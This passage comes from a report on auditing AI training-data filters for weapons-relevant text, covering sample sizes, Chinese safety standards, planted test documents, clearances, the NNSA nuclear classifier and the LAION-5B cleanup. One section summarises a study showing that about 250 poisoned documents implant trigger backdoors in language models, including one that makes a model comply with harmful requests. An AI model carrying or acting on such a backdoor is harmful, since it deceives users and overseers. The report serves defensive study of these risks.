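In the corpus with 1,500 hazardous documents, p is one in 10 million, so the sample needs about 30 million documents. Someone reading one a minute for eight hours a day would need 62,500 working days, which is a year's work for about 250 people. They would find three hazardous documents on average. The table shows what smaller samples could rule out if the readers found nothing.

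| Documents read, none of them hazardous | Highest likely share of hazardous documents | Hazardous documents that could remain among 15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 750 million |
| 4,000 | 0.075% | 11 million |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1.5 million |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 15,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1,500 |

According to the PCAOB, population size has virtually no effect on sample size unless the population is very small. This is true if the auditor cares about the share of bad items. If the auditor cares about a fixed number of hazardous documents, the sample has to grow with the corpus. Finding one of 1,500 hazardous documents among 30 billion would take a sample of 60 million.

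Finding a hazardous document also wouldn't give the auditor a good estimate of how many the corpus contained. If a sample of 30 million documents included exactly one, the total could plausibly be anywhere from about 13 to 2,800.

These figures assume that readers never make mistakes. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025) calls the risk of such mistakes non-sampling risk, which includes failing to recognise an error in an item the auditor has checked. If readers recognised only four in five hazardous documents, the sample would have to grow to 37.5 million. False alarms would be a bigger problem. Readers who wrongly flagged one ordinary document in 10,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms and about three real finds.

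Several of the council's other sampling rules would suit a filter audit. The auditor has to get evidence that the population is complete before drawing a sample, so a developer couldn't simply supply a list of files that left out the journals. An item the auditor can't test counts as an error, so the auditor would treat a file the developer had lost as unfiltered.

The rule on anomalies is probably the most useful, because a developer whose filter missed a document will be tempted to call it a freak case. Under the British standard, the auditor can accept this only in extremely rare circumstances, after more tests have shown with a high degree of certainty that the error isn't typical. If several errors share a feature, the auditor may also check every other item with that feature. For example, if three hazardous papers came from the same publisher, the auditor would have good reason to search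 everything the developer had licensed from that publisher.

### Sampling the highest-scoring documents

Auditors can reduce the work by dividing a population into strata and concentrating on those where errors are most likely. For a corpus, a classifier could score every document and the auditor could sample from the highest-scoring ones. The classifier has to differ from the developer's, since the developer's filter has already removed the documents it scored highly.

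Suppose the auditor's classifier puts 90 percent of the remaining hazardous documents in its top-scored 0.1 percent. That layer has 15 million documents, of which 1,350 are hazardous, or about one in 11,000. A sample of about 33,000 of them has a 95 percent chance of including at least one hazardous document. Six readers could read the sample in 12 working days.

The other 150 hazardous documents are scattered among almost 15 billion documents. A random sample would need about 300 million documents from this layer to have the same chance of including one. If the auditor read another 33,000 there, the chance would be about one in 3,000.

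Under the Financial Reporting Council's rules, an auditor can apply the result from one layer only to that layer. This matters here because the top layer doesn't show how many hazardous documents the classifier ranked low. The top layer would contain 1,350 hazardous documents if the classifier put 90 percent of 1,500 there, or if it put only 10 percent of 13,500 there. In both cases, the auditor would draw the same sample and probably get a similar result.

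Financial auditors can often safely give small balances less attention. If a fifth of a company's customers owe 90 percent of the money, the remaining balances can't contain a very large overstatement. A classifier's score doesn't limit the harm a document could cause in the same way. It measures how much the document resembles known hazardous text, so a short forum post with a low score could still contain the most dangerous method in the corpus.

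Dividing the corpus by source avoids part of this problem, because the auditor doesn't have to trust a classifier. If most of the missed documents, say 1,350, came from one unfiltered archive of a million papers, a random sample of 4,000 papers from that archive would have a 99.5 percent chance of including at least one. A sample of the same size drawn from the whole corpus would almost certainly include none.

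### China's rule of 4,000 documents

China already has a sampling rule for AI training data. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from the national cybersecurity standards committee TC260, required people to check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items, of which at least 96 percent had to pass. It also required keyword lists, classifiers or similar tools to be used to check at least 10 percent of the training data, and at least 98 percent of that sample had to pass.

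The same numbers appear in the successor, the Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The tests are now in an appendix labelled "for reference", and the 4,000 items apply to each type of data, such as text or images. The main part of the standard requires developers to filter all their training data and bars them from using a source if more than 5 percent of a sample from it contains illegal or "unhealthy" information.

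A corpus of 15 billion documents could pass the manual test with about 600 million bad ones, or 4 percent. If exactly 96 percent of a 4,000-document sample passed, that result would be consistent with about 510 million to 690 million bad documents in the corpus. In the software test, a 2 percent failure rate would mean 300 million bad documents.

The rule serves a different purpose from a weapons filter. An item passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which include subversion of the state, discrimination, pornography, copyright infringement and privacy violations. Weapons aren't on either list, although some methods for making them might count as endangering national security. The 2024 document mentions biological and chemical weapons separately, as a long-term concern. A limit of a few percent may be reasonable for insults or obscenity, because the material is common and a single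 example does little damage.

The test would be almost useless for detecting residual hazardous data. A random sample of 4,000 would include one of the 1,500 hazardous documents only once in 2,500 attempts. Even then, the corpus would pass, because the rule allows 160 failures. To exclude a corpus with more than 1,500 hazardous documents, the rule would have to require a pass rate of 99.99999 percent, and 4,000 documents are far too few to measure that. The limit for each source is just as loose. A licensed archive of a million papers could contain 40,000 on dangerous pathogens and still be acceptable, although the developer would have to filter it afterwards.

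Under the 2024 rules, the company could carry out the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it did the assessment itself, at least three people in positions of responsibility, including the company's legal representative, had to sign the report. This made it harder for managers to blame an engineer for a false result, but it didn't make the assessor independent.

The newer standard has better methods for checking records. An assessor reviews at least a tenth of the company's source assessments and checks that at least 1,000 items the company collected itself have records such as timestamps and sources. Both steps would be useful in any audit of data lineage.

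China issued a companion standard specifically for training data in April 2025. Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology worked from the draft, the Standardization Administration of China's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, and had not found a public copy of the final text.

### The 250-document experiment

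Choosing a sensible limit for residual hazardous data requires a rough idea of how many documents it takes to affect a model. An experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute suggests that the number can be surprisingly small, at least for one kind of effect.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after the trigger. Each malicious document contained ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens.

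The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents into the training data. Larger models were trained on more ordinary text, about 20 tokens per parameter in the standard setting. To measure the backdoor, they compared how unpredictable each model's output was with and without the trigger.

The attack failed with 100 malicious documents but worked with 250 on every size of model, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the 13-billion-parameter model's training tokens.

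Souly and colleagues also taught a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger, and fine-tuned a finished chatbot to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. In both cases, as before, the number of malicious documents mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor.

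If the pattern held for a corpus of 15 billion documents, 250 documents would be one in 60 million, and a random sample would need about 180 million documents for a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them. That is a big extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment was trained on 260 billion tokens, less than a fiftieth of the tokens in such a corpus.

### Why a backdoor is only an analogy

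A backdoor is a simple pattern repeated many times. In all 250 documents, the same trigger phrase precedes nonsense, and ordinary text doesn't contradict this pattern because the trigger hardly ever appears there. Hazardous documents that a filter has missed are much more varied. One might describe how to grow a virus and another how to store it, with no fact repeated often enough for the model to learn it well.

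The behaviours in the experiment also required little new knowledge. A model needs no expertise to produce gibberish, and the model that switched to German must already have known some German. The fine-tuned chatbot comes closest to a weapons risk, but the malicious examples only changed when it would answer. Helping someone make a pathogen requires knowing many correct details and how they fit together.

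So the limit for hazardous text might be much higher than 250 documents. It could also be lower. The rest of the corpus doesn't help an attacker plant a backdoor, but a model trained on millions of legitimate biology papers may lack only a few details. A single document containing them might be enough if the developer used it several times in training.

The reason to be suspicious of percentages probably still applies. A developer could truthfully report that hazardous text made up less than 0.0002 percent of its training data. That would sound negligible, but in this experiment a smaller share changed a model's behaviour.

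### How much missed text would restore a capability

*Deep Ignorance* offers some indirect evidence on hazardous knowledge itself. Its filter was imperfect and must have missed some of the proxy material, but the filtered models still did no better than chance on one of the two sets of test questions. A model of that size can evidently be trained on some of this text without learning much from it.

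The study's fine-tuning attack used proxy text equivalent to about 305,000 documents of 1,000 tokens each, some 200 times the 1,500 in the hypothetical corpus, yet the filtered models still didn't reach the level of the unfiltered one. This is only partly reassuring, because text that an attacker feeds to a finished model may have a different effect from text scattered through its original training, and larger models tend to learn more from each example.

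A developer could directly measure how many hazardous documents are material. It would add 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 proxy documents to separate copies of a filtered corpus, train otherwise identical models on the copies and test each model on the proxy documents' subject. If the scores began to rise at 10,000, the auditor could set the limit well below that. Repeating the test with models of several sizes would show whether the number of documents or their share of the corpus mattered more.

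Training every model from scratch would be expensive. Souly and colleagues saved money in their language-switching tests by resuming the training of an existing model for a few hundred steps, and the same shortcut might work here. But their backdoor faded, so a short test could exaggerate how long the knowledge lasts.

Until someone has such results for models similar to the one under audit, any limit will be partly a guess. The auditor should state the limit in the report so that readers can judge whether it should be lower. Financial auditors also have to revise their threshold if they learn something during the audit that would have led them to set a different one.

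### Full-text indexes

Under IFAC's standard, auditors cannot skip a test that has no alternative just because it is difficult or expensive. For a training corpus, several alternatives are more practical than random sampling.

A full-text index lets an auditor find every occurrence of a phrase without reading the whole corpus. One common type, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there, so all occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in the list. To find the first one, a program compares the phrase with the text at the middle position, keeps the half of the list that must contain it, and repeats. Narrowing 15 trillion positions to one takes about 44 steps, so finding both the first and last occurrences takes about 88.

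The index is large, but a developer could manage it. Each position needs a number of about 6 bytes, so the list of positions would take up about 90 terabytes. The tokens, at 3 bytes each, would add 45 terabytes. OpenAI gave the news publishers access to several hundred terabytes of data, so storage on this scale is feasible. Sorting the list would take much more computation than any search of it.

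The index covers every document, so searching it for an exact phrase carries no sampling risk. An auditor could count how often the name of a dangerous strain appears before and after filtering. But, like the publishers' searches, the index can't find the same knowledge expressed in other words.

An index also creates a security problem. Someone allowed to make unlimited queries could ask which word follows a phrase, add that word and ask again, until they had reconstructed a whole document. Even an index that returned only counts would allow this, because a user could try every possible next word and see which had a count above zero. The developer would have to limit the number of queries or refuse to report on long phrases.

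### Scanning again with an independent classifier

An auditor can also run a second classifier over everything the filter kept. At the speed and price assumed earlier for the *Deep Ignorance* filter, scanning 15 trillion tokens would take about six weeks and cost around $235,000.

That price is low because the classifier ran only on documents flagged by the word list, fewer than one in ten. An independent scan shouldn't use the same shortcut, since it would skip the documents that the developer's word list missed. If the classifier accounted for most of the cost, running it on every document could cost nearly $3 million. Scanning a random tenth of the corpus would cut this to under $300,000 and still cover about 150 of the 1,500 hazardous documents.

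The scan alone is not conclusive, because hazardous documents are so rare that even a good classifier flags far more ordinary ones. If it flagged 0.1 percent of the corpus, people would have 15 million documents to check, which is the top layer in the earlier example, and would have to sample from them.

If the developer has kept the unfiltered data, the auditor can estimate the total number of target items in it by comparing the results of two classifiers. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking and releasing one catch and then counting the marked fish in a second. If two independent searches find a and b items, with m in common, the total is about a × b ÷ m.

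Suppose that in part of the unfiltered corpus, the developer's filter finds 900 documents that experts confirm are hazardous. The auditor's classifier finds 800, including 720 of the same documents. The estimated total is 900 × 800 ÷ 720, or 1,000. The filter therefore missed about 100 documents, including 20 that neither search found.

The estimate is too low if both classifiers tend to miss the same documents. With 780 documents in common, the estimate would be about 920 even if the true total were 1,000. Two classifiers trained on the same papers would probably have this problem, so the auditor's classifier should be trained on different examples and preferably use a different classification method. The estimate is best treated as a minimum.

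### Planted test documents

The easiest way to measure recall is to plant labelled documents in the unfiltered data and count how many the filter removes. Because the auditor already knows where these documents are, there is no need to search for rare ones. In the private-corpus trial, which used the same principle, one-word searches found between 57 and 79 percent of the known documents.

If the filter removes 285 of 300 planted documents, its recall is about 95 percent, with a plausible range of 92 to 97. The size of the corpus makes no difference. The auditor can then estimate what remains from what the filter removed:

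hazardous documents remaining = hazardous documents removed × (1 − recall) ÷ recall

If the filter removed 28,500 hazardous documents and its recall is 95 percent, it missed an estimated 1,500. Over the plausible range of recall, the estimate runs from roughly 900 to 2,500. The auditor can get this useful estimate from 300 test documents, whereas a random sample of 30 million might have turned up only two or three hazardous ones. The auditor still needs experts to read a sample of the removed documents to estimate how many were hazardous.

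If the materiality limit were 1,500, this result wouldn't support a clean opinion, because the true number could easily be higher. The Financial Reporting Council warns auditors that the closer an estimate is to the limit, the more likely the true figure is to exceed it. Planting 3,000 documents would narrow the range to about 1,300 to 1,750, which still includes the limit. The developer would have to improve the filter, or the auditor would have to justify a higher limit.

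Planting test documents in every source would also show whether the filter had skipped a source. If all the test documents in one archive survived, the filter almost certainly never ran on it. The auditor can use the same documents to measure what share the second classifier puts in its top-scored layer, and use that figure instead of the 90 percent assumed in the earlier example.

The auditor should keep a hash of each planted document and confirm before training begins that the developer has deleted any that got through the filter. Otherwise, the audit could add hazardous knowledge to the model. Harmless substitutes, like the mild biological agents in the private-corpus trial, would avoid this danger, but the filter would have to target them too. The developer also mustn't be able to recognise the planted documents by their date, format or origin, so the auditor should insert them in the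 raw files before the developer processes them.

The cost of the WMDP collection suggests that good test documents are expensive. An auditor would want a wider variety, including forum posts, translations, scanned pages with spelling errors and text rewritten by a language model, and should report recall separately for each kind. A filter could average 95 percent recall while removing nearly every scientific paper but only half of the forum posts. The estimate also can't cover types of document that nobody thought to plant, which the filter's designers may well have overlooked too.

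## Clearances and handling rules for weapons-relevant data

A successful filter audit produces a list of hazardous documents that the filter missed, whichever method the auditors use. The list is more dangerous than the corpus because it spares someone looking for weapons knowledge from searching billions of ordinary pages. A description of how the filter failed is also risky. If a report revealed that the filter missed most translated papers, someone could publish translations for future models to be trained on, or choose the model most likely to have been trained on such papers.

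The developer needs the list to delete the documents, and a second auditor may want to check it, so the auditor can't just destroy it. Someone has to decide who may read the list, where they may keep it and how much the published report can reveal.

### British and American clearances

Governments already vet people before letting them handle dangerous information. Britain classifies government information as OFFICIAL, SECRET or TOP SECRET according to the harm a leak could do, as the Institute for Government's *Government security vetting* explains. People who regularly work with SECRET material need a Security Check, which covers criminal records, credit history and the files of MI5, the domestic intelligence service. Those who regularly work with TOP SECRET material need Developed Vetting, which adds a detailed interview, a full review of finances and interviews with people who know the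 applicant. The government's guidance, *National security vetting*, also requires Developed Vetting for frequent, uncontrolled access to Category I nuclear material, the most sensitive kind.

The department responsible for a post decides which clearance the post requires. An auditor at a private firm would therefore need a government department to sponsor the work before vetting could begin.

Most kinds of US government secrets are classified only when an official decides to classify them. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, however, information about designing or making nuclear weapons, or producing the nuclear material for them, is Restricted Data from the moment someone creates it, unless the government has declassified it. It isn't settled how far this rule binds private people who work from public sources. In 1979 the government sued the magazine *The Progressive* to stop an article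 about the hydrogen bomb that its author had pieced together largely from unclassified material. The government dropped the case after others published similar information. An auditor who gathers nuclear documents from a web crawl would be wise to consult the Department of Energy before making a list of them.

The Department of Energy's highest clearance, the Q access authorization, involves the same process as a Top Secret clearance. It is also required for access to Restricted Data at the lower Secret level, according to ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with clearances. The department normally accepts a Top Secret clearance from another agency for a job that requires a Q.

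Biology has no equivalent of Restricted Data. The American government can ordinarily classify biological information only if the government owns or controls it, so a private auditor's list of virology papers that a filter missed would be an ordinary business secret. The list might be more useful to an attacker than many classified reports, but the laws on classified information wouldn't protect it. The developer would have to rely on contracts to keep it confidential, even if everyone who read it had a clearance.

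### Long waits and a shortage of qualified people

The British figures in the table are targets from the National Audit Office's *Investigation into the performance of UK Security Vetting*. The American waiting times for defence contractors come from a ClearanceJobs article, and the Department of Energy's figure for early 2023 comes from an earlier one.

| Clearance | Processing time |
|---|---|
| UK Security Check | Target of 25 days for 85 percent of cases |
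| UK Developed Vetting | Target of 95 days for 85 percent of cases |
| US Secret, defence contractors | 197 days |
| US Top Secret, defence contractors | 243 days |
| US Top Secret, Department of Energy | 109 days |

Britain's vetting service missed these targets for long periods after mid-2021. It was meeting all its targets by November 2025, according to the minister's written answer *United Kingdom Security Vetting* (Jarvis, 2025). But the Institute for Government warns that Developed Vetting can still take over six months.

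The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) puts American background investigations for Top Secret cases at 60 days, down from 157, but this excludes the slowest tenth. The number of pending cases rose from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the summer. Officials must also decide each case after the investigation ends, which took 126 days of the 243-day wait for contractors.

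Getting a Top Secret clearance would probably take an assessor longer than Apollo's four-month stay at OpenAI. It would be more practical to keep a pool of assessors who already have clearances, because transferring a clearance to a new employer can be quick. Within the US defence department, a transfer takes about two days.

Few people would have both a clearance and the necessary expertise in pathogens and classifiers. Most scientists with weapons expertise work in government laboratories, and few of them have filtered a web crawl. American clearances are normally open only to US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. Huawei's centre in Britain managed to staff a vetted team, but it needed software engineers, who didn't also have to understand weapons.

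One way around the shortage is to divide the work so that nobody needs both kinds of knowledge. In the next two cases, two sides divided the work this way, using material that one of them wasn't allowed to see.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, built a classifier that separates harmless conversations about nuclear subjects from concerning ones. The NNSA knows which questions to an AI model are dangerous but can't always tell a company why, while Anthropic can see what people ask its Claude models but has to protect their privacy. The classifier monitors conversations and doesn't filter training data, but an audit of a filter for nuclear data would involve the same secrets.

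Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA began testing Claude in April 2024, in what Anthropic believed was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help distinguish questions about weapons from those about energy, medicine or policy. NNSA withheld the classified knowledge behind the list but, as Anthropic's *Nuclear safeguards for AI* explains, wrote the list itself at a classification level that the company's staff could read.

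Anthropic turned the list into a classifier. To test it without sharing users' conversations, Anthropic took example prompts from NNSA and generated more than 300 synthetic ones (FedScoop, *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*). NNSA checked whether the classifier's scores matched the correct labels, and Anthropic used NNSA's comments to refine it.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2 percent. These figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning. In a set of 300, that leaves about 80 harmless prompts, which is too few to rule out a low false alarm rate. A classifier that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts would still get all 80 right about 45 percent of the time. If one in 1,000 real conversations about nuclear subjects were concerning,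 a 1 percent false alarm rate would produce about 10 false alarms for each concerning conversation caught.

The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic used it on real conversations, flagging some that were only about news from the Middle East. Anthropic recognised these as harmless after a second system summarised several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. This is better evidence than the synthetic test, although Anthropic doesn't say how many of the testers' prompts the classifier missed.

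The main weakness of this method for an audit is that the classifier and the test were both based on NNSA's guidance. If NNSA kept a subject off the list because it was too sensitive, and also left it out of the example prompts, the classifier could miss that subject and still pass.

NNSA could avoid this by testing a developer's filter on classified documents inside its own secure environment and reporting only the recall, the share of those documents the filter caught. It has already run a large language model in such an environment, and a filter is far smaller. If the recall was low, the developer would not know which subjects the filter missed, so NNSA would have to decide whether it could safely name a broad subject to work on.

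### Cleaning the LAION-5B image dataset

Most American institutions may not legally view child sexual abuse material, even to verify a finding, according to an article in the AI Incident Database. Researchers often use perceptual hashing instead, which gives each image a fingerprint that survives small changes such as resizing. They compare these fingerprints with those of known abuse images collected by authorised bodies.

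Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, used this method on LAION-5B, the nonprofit LAION's public dataset of 5.8 billion links to captioned web images. According to 404 Media, the dataset was used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel published the findings in December 2023 in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023). The Canadian Centre for Child Protection validated them with Microsoft's PhotoDNA hashing tool, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023). The validated total was 1,008 working links to confirmed or likely abuse material.

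LAION withdrew the dataset at once and spent eight months cleaning it. It obtained 16.2 million hashes from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, along with 3,114 from Thiel (LAION, 2024). It compared these with hashes of the dataset's images, which it had computed in 2023 to protect against tampering, and removed 2,236 links without opening any of them.

The size of a hash list was a poor guide to its usefulness. The Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million hashes matched 18 links, while Thiel's 3,114 matched 1,714, because he had compiled them by searching this dataset. LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and says this refutes claims of many thousands. The bound covers only material that these bodies already knew about, since matching can't detect uncatalogued images.

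LAION also had to avoid helping people find the links it had removed, because anyone with the old dataset could compare it with the new one, Re-LAION-5B, and see what was missing. But LAION's less strict version also leaves out about 65 million other samples that its filters scored as likely to be unsafe, so only about one removed link in 29,000 was a match. A developer that published a filtered text corpus would face the same problem if anyone had the original. A very precise filter would make it worse, because nearly everything missing would be hazardous.

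LAION complains that it learned of Thiel's report from the press, a day before publication. It argues that researchers should warn an organisation before publishing so that it can remove harmful content. The same rule would suit a filter audit, with a deadline so that the developer couldn't delay the report indefinitely.

### Why hash matching fails for knowledge

Hash matching works for abuse images because the image itself is illegal, and a resized copy is still recognisably the same image. But a hazardous method is just as dangerous after it is reworded or translated, and both hash matching and the news publishers' searches for exact runs of words would miss the new version.

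No authorised body collects hazardous biology papers the way the Canadian centre collects abuse images, either. Most of the papers are legal, and experts disagree about which are dangerous. If such a body did circulate hashes of published papers, the hashes would hide very little, because anyone could hash every paper in a scientific library and see which ones matched. LAION suggests mixing in large numbers of irrelevant hashes, which would help, but an attacker could discard most of the decoys by looking only at papers on viruses.

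### Limiting what an audit spreads

Harmless stand-ins, such as the biological agents in the private-corpus trial, let auditors publish everything about a test. They are useful for training readers and trying out the software, but someone eventually has to handle the real material to audit a real weapons filter.

Splitting the team reduces the number of people who see the dangerous text. Engineers can run the searches and see only document numbers and scores, while specialists read the text and return labels. Most of the reading doesn't need a specialist. In the earlier example, auditors read about 33,000 high-scoring documents to find around three hazardous ones. If ordinary readers discarded the obviously harmless 99 percent, a cleared biologist could read the remaining 330 in a day. The ordinary readers would still see a few dangerous documents and might discard one without recognising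 it, so the biologist should also check a sample of their rejects.

A split team finds it harder to learn from mistakes. An engineer who is told only that document 4,071 was hazardous can't tell whether the filter missed it because of unfamiliar vocabulary or a badly scanned page. The biologist could give the engineer a reason from a fixed list, such as "translation" or "informal wording", without revealing the document's subject.

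An aggregate-only report contains only totals, such as the filter's recall and the number of sources it covered. Even totals can be too specific. A recall of 95 percent for the whole corpus is fairly safe to publish, but an attacker who sees a recall of 20 percent for one family of viruses learns what to look for. The auditor could publish detailed figures once the developer had corrected the filter and retrained the model. If people have already downloaded the weights, some of those figures may have to stay confidential.

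A classified annex can hold the details, but a government must own and protect it. The developer's engineers couldn't read it without clearances, and neither could most foreign regulators, including officials at the EU AI Office. The audit would need a second version that engineers could use, much as NNSA wrote its risk indicators so that Anthropic could read them.

### Tiered controls for biological data

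Several American proposals in 2026 would give biology some of the handling rules it lacks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much a type of data could help an AI model learn dangerous capabilities. The levels cover newly created scientific data, such as genetic sequences and laboratory measurements, not text from the web. The last column of the table, which isn't part of the proposal, suggests how an auditor might apply the levels to audit material.

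| Level | Data | Main controls | Comparable audit material |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nearly all biological data | None required | Overall recall, sample sizes |
| 1 | General data on viruses of animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, audit logs, download limits | Recall for each kind of document |
| 2 | Traits of viruses that could cause animal pandemics | Verified identity, hardware keys, watermarks | Word list and threshold |
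| 3 | Traits of viruses that infect humans | Approval of each use, secure research environment | Single missed documents |
| 4 | Changes that make potential pandemic viruses more dangerous | Advance screening of users, fullest monitoring | Complete list of missed documents with experts' notes |

Watermarks would be particularly useful for an audit because, if each reader's copy of the list contained different hidden marks, investigators could trace a leak to its source. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest decoys, fake records that raise an alarm when someone opens them. They would extend output checking in secure research environments to block dangerous sequences and laboratory instructions as well as personal details.

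The levels rest on limited evidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues call them hypotheses for testing. Leaving virus data out of training made two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, worse at tasks involving viruses, and retraining Evo 2 on such data restored some of that ability. But some models predict from sequences alone how well a virus will reproduce, which could mean that the lower levels need stricter controls.

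An estimated 1 percent of biological data would face restrictions, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, an interview with one of the authors. Critics may still worry that restrictions would slow the response to an emergency, a question a University of Virginia researcher takes up in *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026). Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for a pathogen causing a serious outbreak. An audit could hardly use the same exception, because an outbreak wouldn't make a list of documents the filter missed any safer.

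EBRC (2026), an American engineering biology consortium, likewise recommends federal systems with tiered access to biological data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) applies tiers to AI tools and sets out how to verify that a user is legitimate. Such checks would be quicker than a security clearance and might be enough for auditors who see only the middle levels.

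### Judging an audit that the public can't read

Secrecy can protect a careless auditor or a powerful company as easily as it protects the public, because a reader can't tell whether someone removed a passage because it was dangerous or embarrassing. Britain's vetting service is a mild example. In *Vetting* (Jarvis, 2025), the minister was asked about average waiting times but gave none. He repeated that the service was meeting its targets, which people outside government have to take on trust.

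LAION goes further and argues that open datasets are safer because anyone can inspect them. LAION is partly right, since Thiel could search LAION-5B without asking permission, and the same links in a private dataset might have gone unnoticed. But everyone else who downloaded the dataset also received the links. Distributing weapons-relevant text that widely is probably too dangerous, and developers with private corpora are unlikely to publish them anyway.

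Most of an audit isn't hazardous, however, and the auditor can publish that part in full, including how it drew the samples, how often the experts disagreed, which sources the audit covered and how many hazardous documents it would tolerate. The Huawei reports contained this kind of detail and were harshly critical without a secret annex. The auditor could also publish its labels for harmless substitute documents, so that outside biologists could judge how accurate its labelling is.

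A second vetted team, from another organisation and preferably another country, could repeat part of the work and publish its own recall figure. Two similar figures would be more convincing than one, provided the second team chose its own test documents. Elected politicians could also check the secret annex. British MPs aren't generally vetted, but members of Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee are, and they could read the annex and report whether the public summary was fair.

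Disputed redactions also need independent review. Bloomfield and colleagues write that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to decide on requests for genetic data, and that scientists find some decisions arbitrary and hard to appeal. They want fixed deadlines for these decisions and a right to appeal to a neutral body. An auditor could have the same right when a developer or an official claims that a finding is too dangerous to publish.
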